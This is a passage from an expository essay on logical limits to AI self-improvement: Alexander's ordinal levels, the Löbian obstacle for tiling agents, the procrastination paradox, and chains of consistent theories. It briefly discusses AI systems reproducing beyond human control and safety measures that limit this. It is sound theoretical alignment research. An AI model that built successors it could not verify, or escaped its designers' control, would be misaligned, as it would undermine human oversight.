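If the parent doesn't know the seed, not much changes. A 64-bit seed allows 2⁶⁴ possible children, and Alexander's argument about a child picked at random applies to them as long as the parent has no information about the draw. Once training finishes, the parent can also get the child's code by reading the file that stores the network, even if it never learns the seed.

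A bigger problem is data that arrive from outside after the parent has fixed the design, such as laboratory measurements, conversations with users, or people's ratings of the child's answers. The three-step program is then missing its data. The parent could try to cover every possible dataset of a given size, since there are only finitely many. But it would then have to know that the child will be truthful whatever the data are, even if they include a textbook of false theorems, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that.

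### A child that learns what its parent did not know

Alexander considers a version of this problem in which the child learns from the world after its creation. He replies that a machine has made only finitely many observations at any moment, so one could tell the parent exactly what they were, and the parent would again know the child's code.

This restores the parent's knowledge but also changes the parent. Suppose T₀ has level ω when it designs T₁. A mathematician then correctly tells T₁ that a certain program is a notation for ω², which raises T₁'s level above ω². If T₀ learns what the mathematician said, and knows that T₁ is truthful, then T₀ totally endorses T₁ and T₀'s level is higher than T₁'s. The theorem is correct about this updated T₀, but T₁'s level is still higher than the level T₀ had when it designed T₁.

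The same thing can happen in every generation. Here are some levels that are compatible with the theorem:

| System | Level when it designs its child | Level after it learns the child's data |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | ω | ω·3 |
| T₁ | ω·2 | ω·4 |
| T₂ | ω·3 | ω·5 |

Each updated parent has a higher level than its child had when the child designed the next system. For example, the updated T₀ has level ω·3, while T₁ has level ω·2 when it designs T₂. Yet the levels in both columns can keep rising forever. The proof that a chain must end requires a single sequence of levels that always falls, and this chain has none because T₁ also gains knowledge before anyone compares it with T₂.

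Giving every system everything that its descendants have learned so far would not repair the argument. After such an update, the levels would fall from T₀ down to the newest system. But when the next generation brings in new data, every system needs another update, and T₀'s level may be a higher ordinal than before. Well-foundedness rules out an infinite descent from a fixed starting point, but not a series of finite descents, each longer than the last and starting from a higher ordinal.

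Alexander makes levels depend on time. To measure real agents at a moment *t*, he imagines ordering them all to list what they know and then isolating them from the world. Only finitely many generations exist at any moment, so a theorem that there is no infinite chain at time *t* excludes nothing that could have happened by then.

This doesn't matter if a chain receives no outside data, because its members' levels then stay the same. Comparisons made at different times form a single descent, so the chain must end if every parent totally endorses its child. If outside data keep arriving, Alexander's reply doesn't show whether the chain must end.

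### Knowing that the child is truthful

The truthfulness condition fits trained systems much less well. Alexander's agents are truthful and know everything that follows from what they know. He recognises that real agents may not cooperate when ordered to list facts in a formal language with their senses cut off. One might assert 1 = 0 out of spite, and another might say nothing or demand its senses back. An agent might also assert A and A → B but never assert B, perhaps because it runs out of memory. Alexander says he can say little about badly behaved agents, and he assigns levels only to the others.

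Current language models would mostly be in the badly behaved group, because they assert falsehoods, including mathematical ones, and often fail to draw conclusions from claims they accept.

A single false claim can leave an agent without a level. For example, the program *e* that lists only itself is not a notation, so an agent that claims O(*e*) has no level under Alexander's definition. Counting only an agent's correct claims would not be a good fix, because an agent that claimed every number is a notation would get credit for all the true notations, and its level would be greater than every computable ordinal.

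A language model's contradictions and its failure to draw every logical consequence of what it asserts partly offset each other. An agent that asserted a contradiction and drew every consequence would assert every sentence in its language, but a language model's errors don't spread this far.

Errors can also spread from a child system to the parent that designed it. Alexander notes that a well-meaning agent may trust a badly behaved one and repeat its false claims. A parent that wrongly trusts its child may then become untruthful itself, in which case the theorem no longer covers the parent or the system that designed it.

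Even if a trained child is truthful, the parent still has to find this out. Developers have test results, but a finite set of tests covers finitely many answers, and the child may know infinitely many sentences. For the sentences that the theorem uses, testing can fail to settle even a single answer, because the claim that a program is a notation is Π¹₁. Someone who runs the program for a year can see what it has printed so far, but not what it will print next, and must also establish that everything it prints is itself a notation.

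Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. These figures indicate how useful the system is, but they fall far short of guaranteeing that everything it asserts about ordinals is true.

Even very strong evidence that a child is truthful might not be enough for the theorem to apply. A parent that is 99% confident that its child is truthful may be about as confident that the program listing the child's notations is itself a notation. But the parent doesn't know this, so the program doesn't count towards the parent's level. The theorem therefore places no limit on a chain in which every parent is 99% confident that its child is truthful.

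However, a parent can know that a trained child is truthful without understanding the network inside it. Suppose the parent adds a proof checker that lets through only sentences that the network has proved in some fixed theory. If the parent knows that the theory is sound, it knows that every sentence the checker lets through is true. The theorem's reasoning then applies to this trained system, if the child is taken to be the network together with its checker. The parent can write a program that lists everything the theory can prove to be a notation, and this program is itself a notation. The child's level can't exceed that program's ordinal, and the parent's level is higher.

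This limit holds even if the network trains on outside data, because the data don't change what the theory can prove. However, the checker also blocks true sentences that the network has good grounds for but can't prove in the theory.

### A lower level and better performance

Alexander accepts that a child with a lower level than its parent may still outperform it in practice. He compares his measure to an IQ test, which gives people a single score even though intelligence probably isn't one-dimensional. He also argues that a generally capable system should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including naming ordinals, so the measure captures at least one aspect of the system's abilities.

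This is a fair defence of the measure, but a system may need different abilities to be good at building AI. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. The average speedup was about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Progress on this test does not seem to require a higher ordinal.

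The objection weakens Alexander's claim that a child must be less intelligent than the parent that totally endorses it, but not the result that a chain of total endorsement is finite. That result has modest practical meaning, because it only implies that an endless chain of parents and children must include a parent that doesn't know its child's code or doesn't know that its child is truthful. Such a parent can still build the child, just as AI companies already build systems without knowing that they are truthful.

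Hibbard's 2011 measure, which is based on performance, might seem more relevant. It gives agents natural-number scores based on a hierarchy of environments, which respond to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. Alexander suggests extending this hierarchy with ordinals so that fewer agents can master all of it. The extension would use a *fast-growing hierarchy*, a series of functions in which later functions eventually outgrow earlier ones. Hibbard's measure would then also take ordinal values.

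Finite scores on Hibbard's original scale are natural numbers, which are also well-founded, so a chain whose finite scores fell in every generation would have to end. But there is no clear reason for the scores to fall. In Alexander's proof, the parent exceeds the child by treating the child's whole list as one new notation. When the score measures performance in an environment, a parent that can run the child's program fast enough can equal the child's score by copying its actions, but copying doesn't give it a higher score. A parent that is too slow may not even equal the child. Alexander's theorem therefore has no obvious counterpart for performance.

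### Parents that keep secrets from each other

Alexander points out an exception that applies even to his idealised agents. Two systems design a child together, and each writes part of the code and hides it from the other. If they trust each other, both may know that the child is truthful, but neither knows its full code. The theorem then allows the child to have a higher level than either of them.

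S cannot get round the secrecy by considering every text that T might have written, even if S knows the maximum length of T's part and so faces only finitely many possibilities, as with random seeds. S can know that U is truthful because T's part comes from a partner S trusts. But S can know this without knowing that every other possible text would also have produced a truthful child, and S has no way to pick out the texts that would.

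The exception is weaker if one system designed both parents. Suppose X₀ designed S and T, each on its own, and knows their codes. X₀ can write a program that simulates S and T at work, joins the two parts they produce, and lists the notations that U would list. If X₀ can also infer that U is truthful, then by Alexander's reasoning U's level is below X₀'s. For example, if S and T both had level ω and U had level ω·2, X₀'s level would have to be above ω·2. Alexander suggests that the law could be extended to grandparents, which would rule out an endless sequence of systems in which each is the only grandparent of the next.

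So S and T can't escape X₀'s limit just by hiding from each other things that X₀ could work out. They need something that X₀ doesn't know, which they might get, for instance, by having separate ancestors or by learning different things from the outside world. This brings back the problem of outside data. Alexander leaves open how the first human-built systems would limit the intelligence of their descendants.

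Alexander also speculates about the consequences for AI research. If long chains require collaboration, researchers who want robust populations of AI systems might build many different kinds. Those who worry about losing control might prefer to limit the variety, or even build only one system, since the theorem would then constrain how far it could reproduce. This would work as a safety measure only if the system received no new outside information and refused to build any child whose code and truthfulness it did not know. These are strong conditions, and the theorem does not ensure that a system would refuse.

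Alexander's exception depends on each parent hiding its code from the other. The many agents at Anthropic don't appear to meet this condition, because they run versions of Claude and contribute to a shared codebase. The people who direct the agents come closer to meeting it. They decide which problems to work on and which results to trust, and no agent has a program that predicts all their decisions.

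### Copies, and what a machine can know about itself

A system could apparently avoid all these difficulties by copying itself. If each copy makes another, the chain never ends. The systems can all be truthful, and without new information they all have the same level.

Alexander replies that a truthful system that knows its own code can certainly print a copy, but it can't know that the copy is truthful. Otherwise it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which Reinhardt's result rules out. The proof doesn't need ordinals. Suppose an agent did know both:

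1. Because it knows its own code, there is a number *n* for which it knows the following: for every *x*, it knows "*x* is not in Wₓ" exactly when *x* is in Wₙ.
2. Taking *x* to be *n*, it knows "*n* is not in Wₙ" exactly when *n* is in Wₙ. The agent knows this equivalence too.
3. Because it knows that it is truthful, it also knows this: if it knows "*n* is not in Wₙ", then *n* is not in Wₙ.
4. Together, these imply that if *n* were in Wₙ, then *n* would not be in Wₙ. The agent can draw the conclusion, so it knows "*n* is not in Wₙ".
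5. By the equivalence in step 2, *n* is in Wₙ. But the agent is truthful, so by step 4, *n* is not in Wₙ. This is a contradiction.

Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved in 2000, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some machine, without knowing which machine it is. More precisely, for each formula φ with a free variable *x*, the machine knows that some program lists exactly the numbers *x* for which it knows φ. Alexander calls this knowledge "local" because the machine knows a separate sentence for each formula instead of one general statement about all of them.

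The proof above no longer produces a contradiction for such a machine, because the machine knows that a suitable number *n* exists but can't name it. The same reasoning leads it to conclude that there is a number *n* such that *n* is not in Wₙ and the machine doesn't know this about *n*. That conclusion can be true. Conversely, Alexander proved in 2014 that a truthful machine can know its exact code if it doesn't have to know that it is truthful.

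A trained system that can read its own weights and the program that runs them is in a good position to know its exact code. If it does know its code and is an agent of Alexander's kind, it can't know that its copies are truthful. Carlson's result suggests another arrangement, in which the system knows that it is truthful but has never read its own weights. An operator could copy the weights for it. The system would know that the copy was identical to itself, and therefore truthful, without knowing the copy's code. This copying could continue forever, with each system knowing that the next one is truthful.

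## Agents that must prove a successor safe before building it

Alexander's agents know things about their children but never decide whether to build one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their agent takes an action, including building a child, only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. A design *tiles* if an agent with that design can approve a child with the same design, which can approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

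### Why the parent has to prove the child's theory sound

Let T be the parent's theory and G the sentence "the goal is achieved". For an action b, let b also stand for the sentence that the agent takes it. Slightly simplified, the parent's rule is:

take b only if T ⊢ b → G.

The original rule also permits actions that provably change nothing of importance.

The child follows the same rule with its own theory T′. Write □′φ for "T′ proves φ". Before building the child, the parent must prove that whatever the child does will achieve G. By examining the child's program, it can prove this much:

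if the child takes b, then □′(b → G).

But the parent needs b → G itself, not just the fact that T′ proves it. So for every action b open to the child, T has to prove

□′(b → G) → (b → G).

In words, T′ is right whenever it proves that an action achieves the goal.

Now suppose that T′ is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves b → G, then b → G" for an action b only if T proves b → G itself. T would therefore have to prove that every action open to the child achieves the goal, including the ones a careful child would reject, and the rule would then screen out nothing.

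Giving the child a stronger theory T′ doesn't help. If the parent's theory T can prove that T′ includes all of T's theorems, then a proof in T that T′ is sound also shows that T is sound, and Löb's theorem applies again.

The obstacle arises when the parent must approve the child before seeing its proofs. If the child has already proved b → G, a parent with the same theory can check the proof and reach the same conclusion. But a parent that could predict all its child's decisions would have little reason to build the child. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to rely on general facts about how the child decides, without predicting its particular actions. They call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

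The problem also arises for agents that compare expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal they either achieve or miss. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action only if it comes with a valid proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's.

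A designer who believes that T is sound can conclude that this agent never does worse, in expectation, than its default. The agent can't use the same argument to approve a successor with the same theory, even if the successor is the agent with its code unchanged. By Löb's theorem, the argument would work only if T proved that every possible action was at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

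Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend the model by arguing that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and that an agent that wants very high confidence in a successor's code would probably use it.

### Dropping a layer of soundness

A parent can avoid the obstacle by giving its child a weaker theory. Let P₀ be Peano arithmetic. P₁ is P₀ with added axioms stating that P₀ is sound. For every formula φ(*n*), these axioms include

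for every *n*, if P₀ proves φ(*n*), then φ(*n*).

P₂ adds the same kind of axioms about P₁, and P₃ adds them about P₂. Each theory in the series proves that the one before it is sound. Suppose T₀ reasons in P₃ and each system gives its child the strongest theory in the series that it can approve:

| System | Its theory | Theory of the child it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| T₀ | P₃ | P₂ |
| T₁ | P₂ | P₁ |
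| T₂ | P₁ | P₀ |
| T₃ | P₀ | none in the series |

The third descendant, T₃, has no layers left. It can't approve a child that reasons with all of Peano arithmetic, because that would require Peano arithmetic to prove its own soundness. Peano arithmetic proves the soundness of any finite subset of its axioms, so T₃ could approve a child that reasons with only such a subset, but the descendants would then lose parts of ordinary arithmetic.

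The theories have already lost useful theorems by T₃. In the hydra game, Peano arithmetic proves for each particular height that the player always beats hydras of that height, but it can't prove this for all heights at once. P₁ can, because it proves that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every height, and its soundness axioms then imply that the player wins at every height. T₂ can therefore prove that the player always wins, but T₃ can't.

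Fallenstein and Soares work through the same descent, starting from a theory with seven layers above ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Their agent can justify only seven rewrites.

A theory with infinitely many layers still gives only a finite chain. Let P_ω contain the axioms of Pₙ for every finite n. P_ω proves each of these theories sound, but not itself. If T₀ reasons in P_ω, it might give T₁ the theory P₁₀₀₀. The layers then run out at T₁₀₀₁, which reasons in plain Peano arithmetic. T₀ could have chosen a larger number, but only a finite one, as in any descent from ω. The chain also ends if it starts at a higher ordinal.

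### An endless chain with a false theorem

One might try to avoid losing a layer in each generation by defining all the theories together. Let Tₙ now also stand for the theory in which the *n*th system reasons, consisting of Peano arithmetic plus axioms stating that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Each theory would then prove the next one sound without directly asserting its own soundness.

This chain is inconsistent. All the theories have the same form, so raising the index of every theory mentioned in a T₀ proof by one gives a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove this, so it proves that if T₀ proves 0 = 1, then T₁ does too. T₀ also has axioms stating that T₁ is sound, so it proves that T₁ doesn't prove 0 = 1, and therefore that T₀ doesn't either. T₀ thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent.

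Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the chain by adding a condition to the axioms. Let ψ(*n*) be the sentence "*n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The axioms added to Tₙ now have the form

ψ(*n*) → (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

For any particular *n*, Peano arithmetic can prove ψ(*n*) by decoding the number and checking the text. Tₙ therefore proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, just as before. But T₀ can no longer carry out the index-raising argument in general, because it would need to prove that ψ(*n*) holds for every *n*. That statement amounts to the consistency of ZFC, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

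The repaired theories are consistent if ZFC is. If T₀ proved a contradiction, the proof would have to use a false axiom, which could only be one of the added ones. An added axiom of T₀ can be false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves something false. T₁ must then have a false axiom too, so ψ(1) is true. Repeating this argument shows that ψ(*n*) is true for every *n*, which implies that ZFC is consistent.

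This argument needs only Peano arithmetic and a notion of truth for arithmetical sentences, so ZFC can carry it out. ZFC can also verify any contradiction in T₀. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore let ZFC prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent.

The chain never ends, and no theory in it is weaker than Peano arithmetic. However, as Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, the theories are unsound. In fact, every one of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let X be the sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" and Y the sentence "every Tₙ proves X". The argument runs as follows:

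1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves Y. Every Tₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves X.
2. Tₙ can now prove X by considering two cases. If *n* codes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then X is true. If it doesn't, the added axioms apply, so Tₙ₊₁ is right about X and X is again true.
3. So if Peano arithmetic proves Y, then Y is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument itself.
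4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves Y, and by steps 1 and 2 every Tₙ proves X.

If ZFC is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, X is false. An agent reasoning in one of these theories would expect a search for a contradiction in ZFC to succeed eventually, and might make plans that depend on finding one.

A consistent theory can have a false theorem because its axioms may describe something other than the ordinary numbers. A *model* of a theory is a structure in which its axioms hold, and every consistent theory has one. *Nonstandard* models of arithmetic contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than any of them. In a model of Tₙ, one of these extra elements has the properties of a code for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, although it doesn't code any actual finite proof.

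### Leaving the goal to the next generation

A better condition than ψ would not have fixed the chain. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky states the Procrastination Theorem, by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It shows that if every theory in an endless chain contains Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, the theories have only nonstandard models, so none of them is true of the ordinary numbers.

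Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the underlying problem by describing an agent whose goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged.

The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will press it even if the next version also waits. If the agent trusts the next version's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can wait. But every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

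One can turn this story into a proof of the theorem. Suppose an endless chain T₀, T₁, T₂, … meets the theorem's conditions and has a definition in arithmetic that its theories can use. Let Lₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent *n* presses the button". Agent *n* presses the button unless Tₙ proves Lₙ. No computer could always follow this rule, because it might never find out that a proof doesn't exist, but the rule still defines which agents press.

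1. Tₙ proves that agent *n* + 1 either presses the button or doesn't press it because Tₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁.
2. If agent *n* + 1 presses, then Lₙ is true.
3. If Tₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁, then Lₙ₊₁ is true, because Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. Some agent after *n* + 1 therefore presses, and Lₙ is again true.
4. So Tₙ proves Lₙ. The same holds for every *n*, so by the rule no agent presses the button. Every Lₙ is therefore false.

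Each theory therefore proves a false sentence about the ordinary numbers, which is the theorem's conclusion. Alexander's endless chains of true theories, in a language without a symbol for 𝒪, can't meet all the conditions of this proof.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that the Löbian obstacle helps here. An agent that reasons in ZFC can't prove that its next version will reason correctly, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. The chain that started with P₃ also succeeds, because its layers of soundness limit how long it can wait. T₀, T₁ and T₂ can each leave the button to a child, but T₃ can't justify leaving it to anyone and presses it.

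The button example also shows a problem with exempting certain children from the proof requirement. Designers who trust T could let an agent build, without a proof, any child that follows the same rules as itself. This might work well for a goal such as never causing an explosion, because if no generation causes one, none ever happens. But with the button, the exemption allows every generation to pass the task to the next, so that no agent completes it.

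Goals of avoiding something forever are easier to handle, because proving that the successor's theory is consistent can be enough. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent.

### Keeping one theory for every generation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had another way round the obstacle, which they called *parametric polymorphism*. Every generation uses the same theory T, which has an extra symbol κ for a natural number. The axioms don't say which number it is. Write φ(κ) for a sentence that may mention κ. T contains Peano arithmetic and the axioms

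if κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

T therefore trusts its own proofs, but only after lowering κ by one.

The axioms are true for any value of κ, by induction from 0. When κ is 0, they are vacuously true, so everything that T proves is also true. When κ is 1, they mean that T's theorems are true when κ is 0, which the previous step established. The theorems are therefore also true when κ is 1, which makes the axioms true when κ is 2, and so on.

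Suppose an agent wants to avoid an explosion, and each generation lasts one step. It takes an action only if T proves that no explosion will happen within κ steps from now. A child that starts one step later follows the same rule. When the parent considers building it, T can prove the following:

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps to worry about.
2. If κ > 0, the child will act only if T proves that its action leads to no explosion within κ steps of its start.
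3. By the axioms, no explosion will happen within κ − 1 steps of the child's start.
4. If building the child doesn't itself cause an explosion, then none will happen within κ steps from now.

The parent can therefore approve the child, which can approve its own child in the same way, and so on indefinitely. An outside observer who knows that T's theorems are true for every value of κ can conclude that no explosion will ever happen, but the agent itself can't.

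The method is less useful for tasks that must be finished. T can't prove that κ is greater than 0, since its axioms are also true when κ is 0. It therefore can't prove that the child will press a button within κ steps, so an agent that needs this proof has to press the button itself. It is also unclear what κ means to the agent. An agent that really believed T would believe that a particular number of steps remained, but couldn't learn what that number was.

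### Changing the logic

Nik Weaver, in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), suggested judging proofs by whether their conclusions are *assertible* instead of whether they are true. He extends Peano arithmetic with a predicate A, where A(φ) means roughly that one is entitled to assert φ. The extended theory can endorse all its own theorems in this sense:

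□φ → A(φ).

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this sentence, because the theory can't in general move from A(φ) to φ.

Weaver's logic for A also differs from ordinary logic because it doesn't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible. For example, the theory refutes the sentence "this sentence is not assertible", but can't prove that the sentence isn't assertible. It proves only that if the sentence is assertible, so is a contradiction.

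A parent using such a theory can show that its child's conclusions are assertible, but not that they are true. The parent can therefore approve the child only if the parent's own rule for acting accepts A(b → G), the statement that b → G is assertible, in place of b → G itself. If the child's rule also accepts A(b → G), the parent can conclude only A(A(b → G)).

It would be convenient to add a rule that removes the extra A:

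A(A(φ)) → A(φ).

But this rule would make every sentence assertible. If the theory proved A(φ), then A(A(φ)) would hold, and the new rule would give A(φ). The theory would therefore prove □A(φ) → A(φ) for every φ, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove A(φ). An agent relying on assertibility could then justify any action.

Without the rule, every generation adds another A. The agent's rule could accept any number of A's, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the parent can't tell in advance how many its child will use.

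Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the axioms that describe belief. Standard logics of belief assume that an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, and that if it believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Such assumptions lead to Löb's theorem once sentences can refer to themselves. Ahrenbach proposes weaker axioms from which the theorem does not follow.

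The drawback is that an agent described by these axioms can't reason about its own beliefs in all the usual ways. The change also doesn't help a parent whose beliefs are the theorems of an ordinary theory such as Peano arithmetic, because proofs in that theory satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem whichever logic the designer uses to describe the parent.

### Agents that weigh probabilities

Another approach is to stop requiring proof. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent might be able to assign a high probability to its own future judgements being right.

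Probabilities don't automatically solve the button problem, though. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox arises in this logic in almost the same form as in systems that use proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reports a similar failure for reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about machines that can consult the same oracle.

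Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. This is a weaker requirement than proving that every later decision will be right.

In this model, an agent has a *policy*, which assigns an action to each observation it might make. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to respond to certain other observations in a particular way. The agent follows *updateless decision theory*. It chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making the observation, calculating expected utility from its beliefs at that point.

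In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, a policy that includes self-modification is worth exactly as much as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent has no reason to modify itself. The authors consider this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, and the agent never has to rely on one decision when making another. A powerful agent also can't realistically work out all its responses in advance.

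The other version chooses a response to one observation at a time, which can create coordination problems. Suppose an agent will choose twice between a red and a green button. It earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it does better by choosing red now, even though choosing green both times would earn more. Such an agent might prefer to modify itself.

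For this version, Demski and colleagues assume these problems away and also restrict the modifications. Suppose that an agent facing observation *o* can force itself to take action *a*′ when it later observes *o*′. Their proof that the agent has no reason to do so works roughly as follows:

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify itself now and taking *a*′ later anyway.
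2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions at *o* and *o*′.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well as this pair if it takes the best ordinary action now and later takes whichever action belongs to the best pair. It doesn't need to know which action that is.
4. The agent is certain that its own decision procedure will choose the later action that belongs to the best pair.
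5. The modification is therefore worth no more than taking the best ordinary action now and leaving the later choice alone.

This parent doesn't predict what its later self will do, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle. However, it shows only that the parent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so the parent might still do so if indifferent.

The paper calls step 3 a strong assumption and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In its model, each modification can affect the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The paper suggests that these limits could be loosened considerably, but not removed completely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can't learn whether an endless series of changes was a good idea, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the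 consequences.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, examines what happens if the agent's estimate in step 3 is slightly wrong. The error carries over to the conclusion without growing. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the estimate is at most 0.05 too low, a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 0.05. The incentive to modify disappears in the long run only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for all the later choices that modifications could affect.

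The agents in these proofs also need to reason consistently about their own probabilities, and no practical method yet provides everything the proofs require. Demski and colleagues hope to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an agent that relies on its earliest beliefs. They conjecture that extra conditions on the method would allow a more realistic theorem.

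### Equals and more capable children

Trusting an equal and trusting a more capable child are different problems, but how much they differ depends on what makes the child more capable. If the child has the same theory as the parent and only finds proofs faster, it counts as an equal in the proof-based models, because the parent's argument depends only on which proofs the child accepts. A solution for equals would therefore also work for a child that searches a million times faster.

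A child is harder to approve if its axioms are stronger than the parent's. Parametric polymorphism doesn't help, because it requires every generation to use the same theory. The parent would need a reason to accept axioms it can't prove, and a fast or reliable proof checker in the child doesn't provide one.

The probabilistic theorem also concerns an agent's trust in its own later decisions. It shows that forcing a particular decision is no better than leaving the choice to the same decision procedure, but it doesn't address whether the agent should replace that procedure with a better one. The difficulty in step 3 is worse when the agent has to judge a replacement. For example, a weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will find a better move than he would, but he may have little idea how much better.

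## How much a parent can prove about its successor in an endless chain

If each parent only needs to prove that its child's theory is consistent, the chain can be endless and every theory in it sound. Paul Christiano and Fallenstein constructed such a chain at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Researchers in proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs as mathematical objects, have determined how much more than consistency each parent can prove without forcing the chain to end.

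### A chain that relies on consistency

Christiano and Fallenstein kept Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's condition ψ(*n*), that *n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC. In their chain, Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

ψ(*n*) → Con(Tₙ₊₁).

The axiom of Tₙ refers to Tₙ₊₁, whose axiom refers to Tₙ₊₂, and so on. By the recursion theorem, a single program can print the axiom for every *n*, using its own code number to refer to the later theories.

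If ZFC is consistent, each theory proves the next one consistent. As in the earlier chain, Peano arithmetic can prove ψ(*n*) for any particular *n*, and Tₙ then derives Con(Tₙ₊₁) from its axiom.

The theories are also sound if ZFC is consistent. The first three steps of the proof take place inside ZFC:

1. Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can refute ψ(*n*) by checking that proof, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing. Tₙ has the same theorems as Peano arithmetic.
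2. Tₙ₋₁ is then equivalent to Peano arithmetic plus the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all these theories are consistent, so T₀ is consistent.
3. ZFC has now proved that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. As with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories, a contradiction in T₀ would therefore let ZFC prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too.
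5. If Tₙ is consistent, so is Tₙ₊₁. Otherwise Tₙ could verify the contradiction in Tₙ₊₁ while also proving that Tₙ₊₁ has none.

Every theory in the chain is therefore consistent, which makes every added axiom true.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used the same condition, but their theories falsely prove that ZFC is inconsistent. The proof of that result infers the Σ₁ sentence "ZFC is inconsistent" from "Tₙ₊₁ proves that ZFC is inconsistent". Knowing that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent justifies this step only for Π₁ sentences, so the argument fails for the new chain.

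The chain doesn't have to mention ZFC. Fallenstein notes that ψ(*n*) can instead be the condition that *n* doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ itself. The theories in the chain are then consistent if all the theories from step 2 are, no matter how many times one adds a consistency statement.

### What Peano arithmetic cannot see

Each Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁), but Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that every Tₙ does so. Suppose it could. Let D be the sentence "at least one theory in the chain is consistent", and consider Peano arithmetic with D as an extra axiom. This theory can reason as follows:

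1. By D, some Tₙ is consistent.
2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ proves D.
3. Tₙ also contains Peano arithmetic. So Peano arithmetic plus D is part of a consistent theory, and is itself consistent.

Peano arithmetic plus D thus proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes D, which means it proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent. This is a contradiction, because the theories are consistent and Peano arithmetic proves nothing false.

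The same argument works for any computable chain. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already proved that no computably enumerable chain of consistent theories containing Peano arithmetic has a descent that Peano arithmetic can prove. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), the three also answered a question from Haim Gaifman by showing that computable descending chains of sound theories exist if Peano arithmetic need not prove the descent.

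In Christiano and Fallenstein's chain, each parent must check one particular number before approving its successor. T₀ checks 0 before approving T₁, and T₁ checks 1 before approving T₂. Every check succeeds, but proving in Peano arithmetic that they all succeed would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

### Which goals consistency protects

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, a parent must prove before building a child that the child's theory is right whenever it proves b → G, where b is an action and G is the goal. If the goal is that some event never happens, the parent only needs to prove that the child's theory is consistent.

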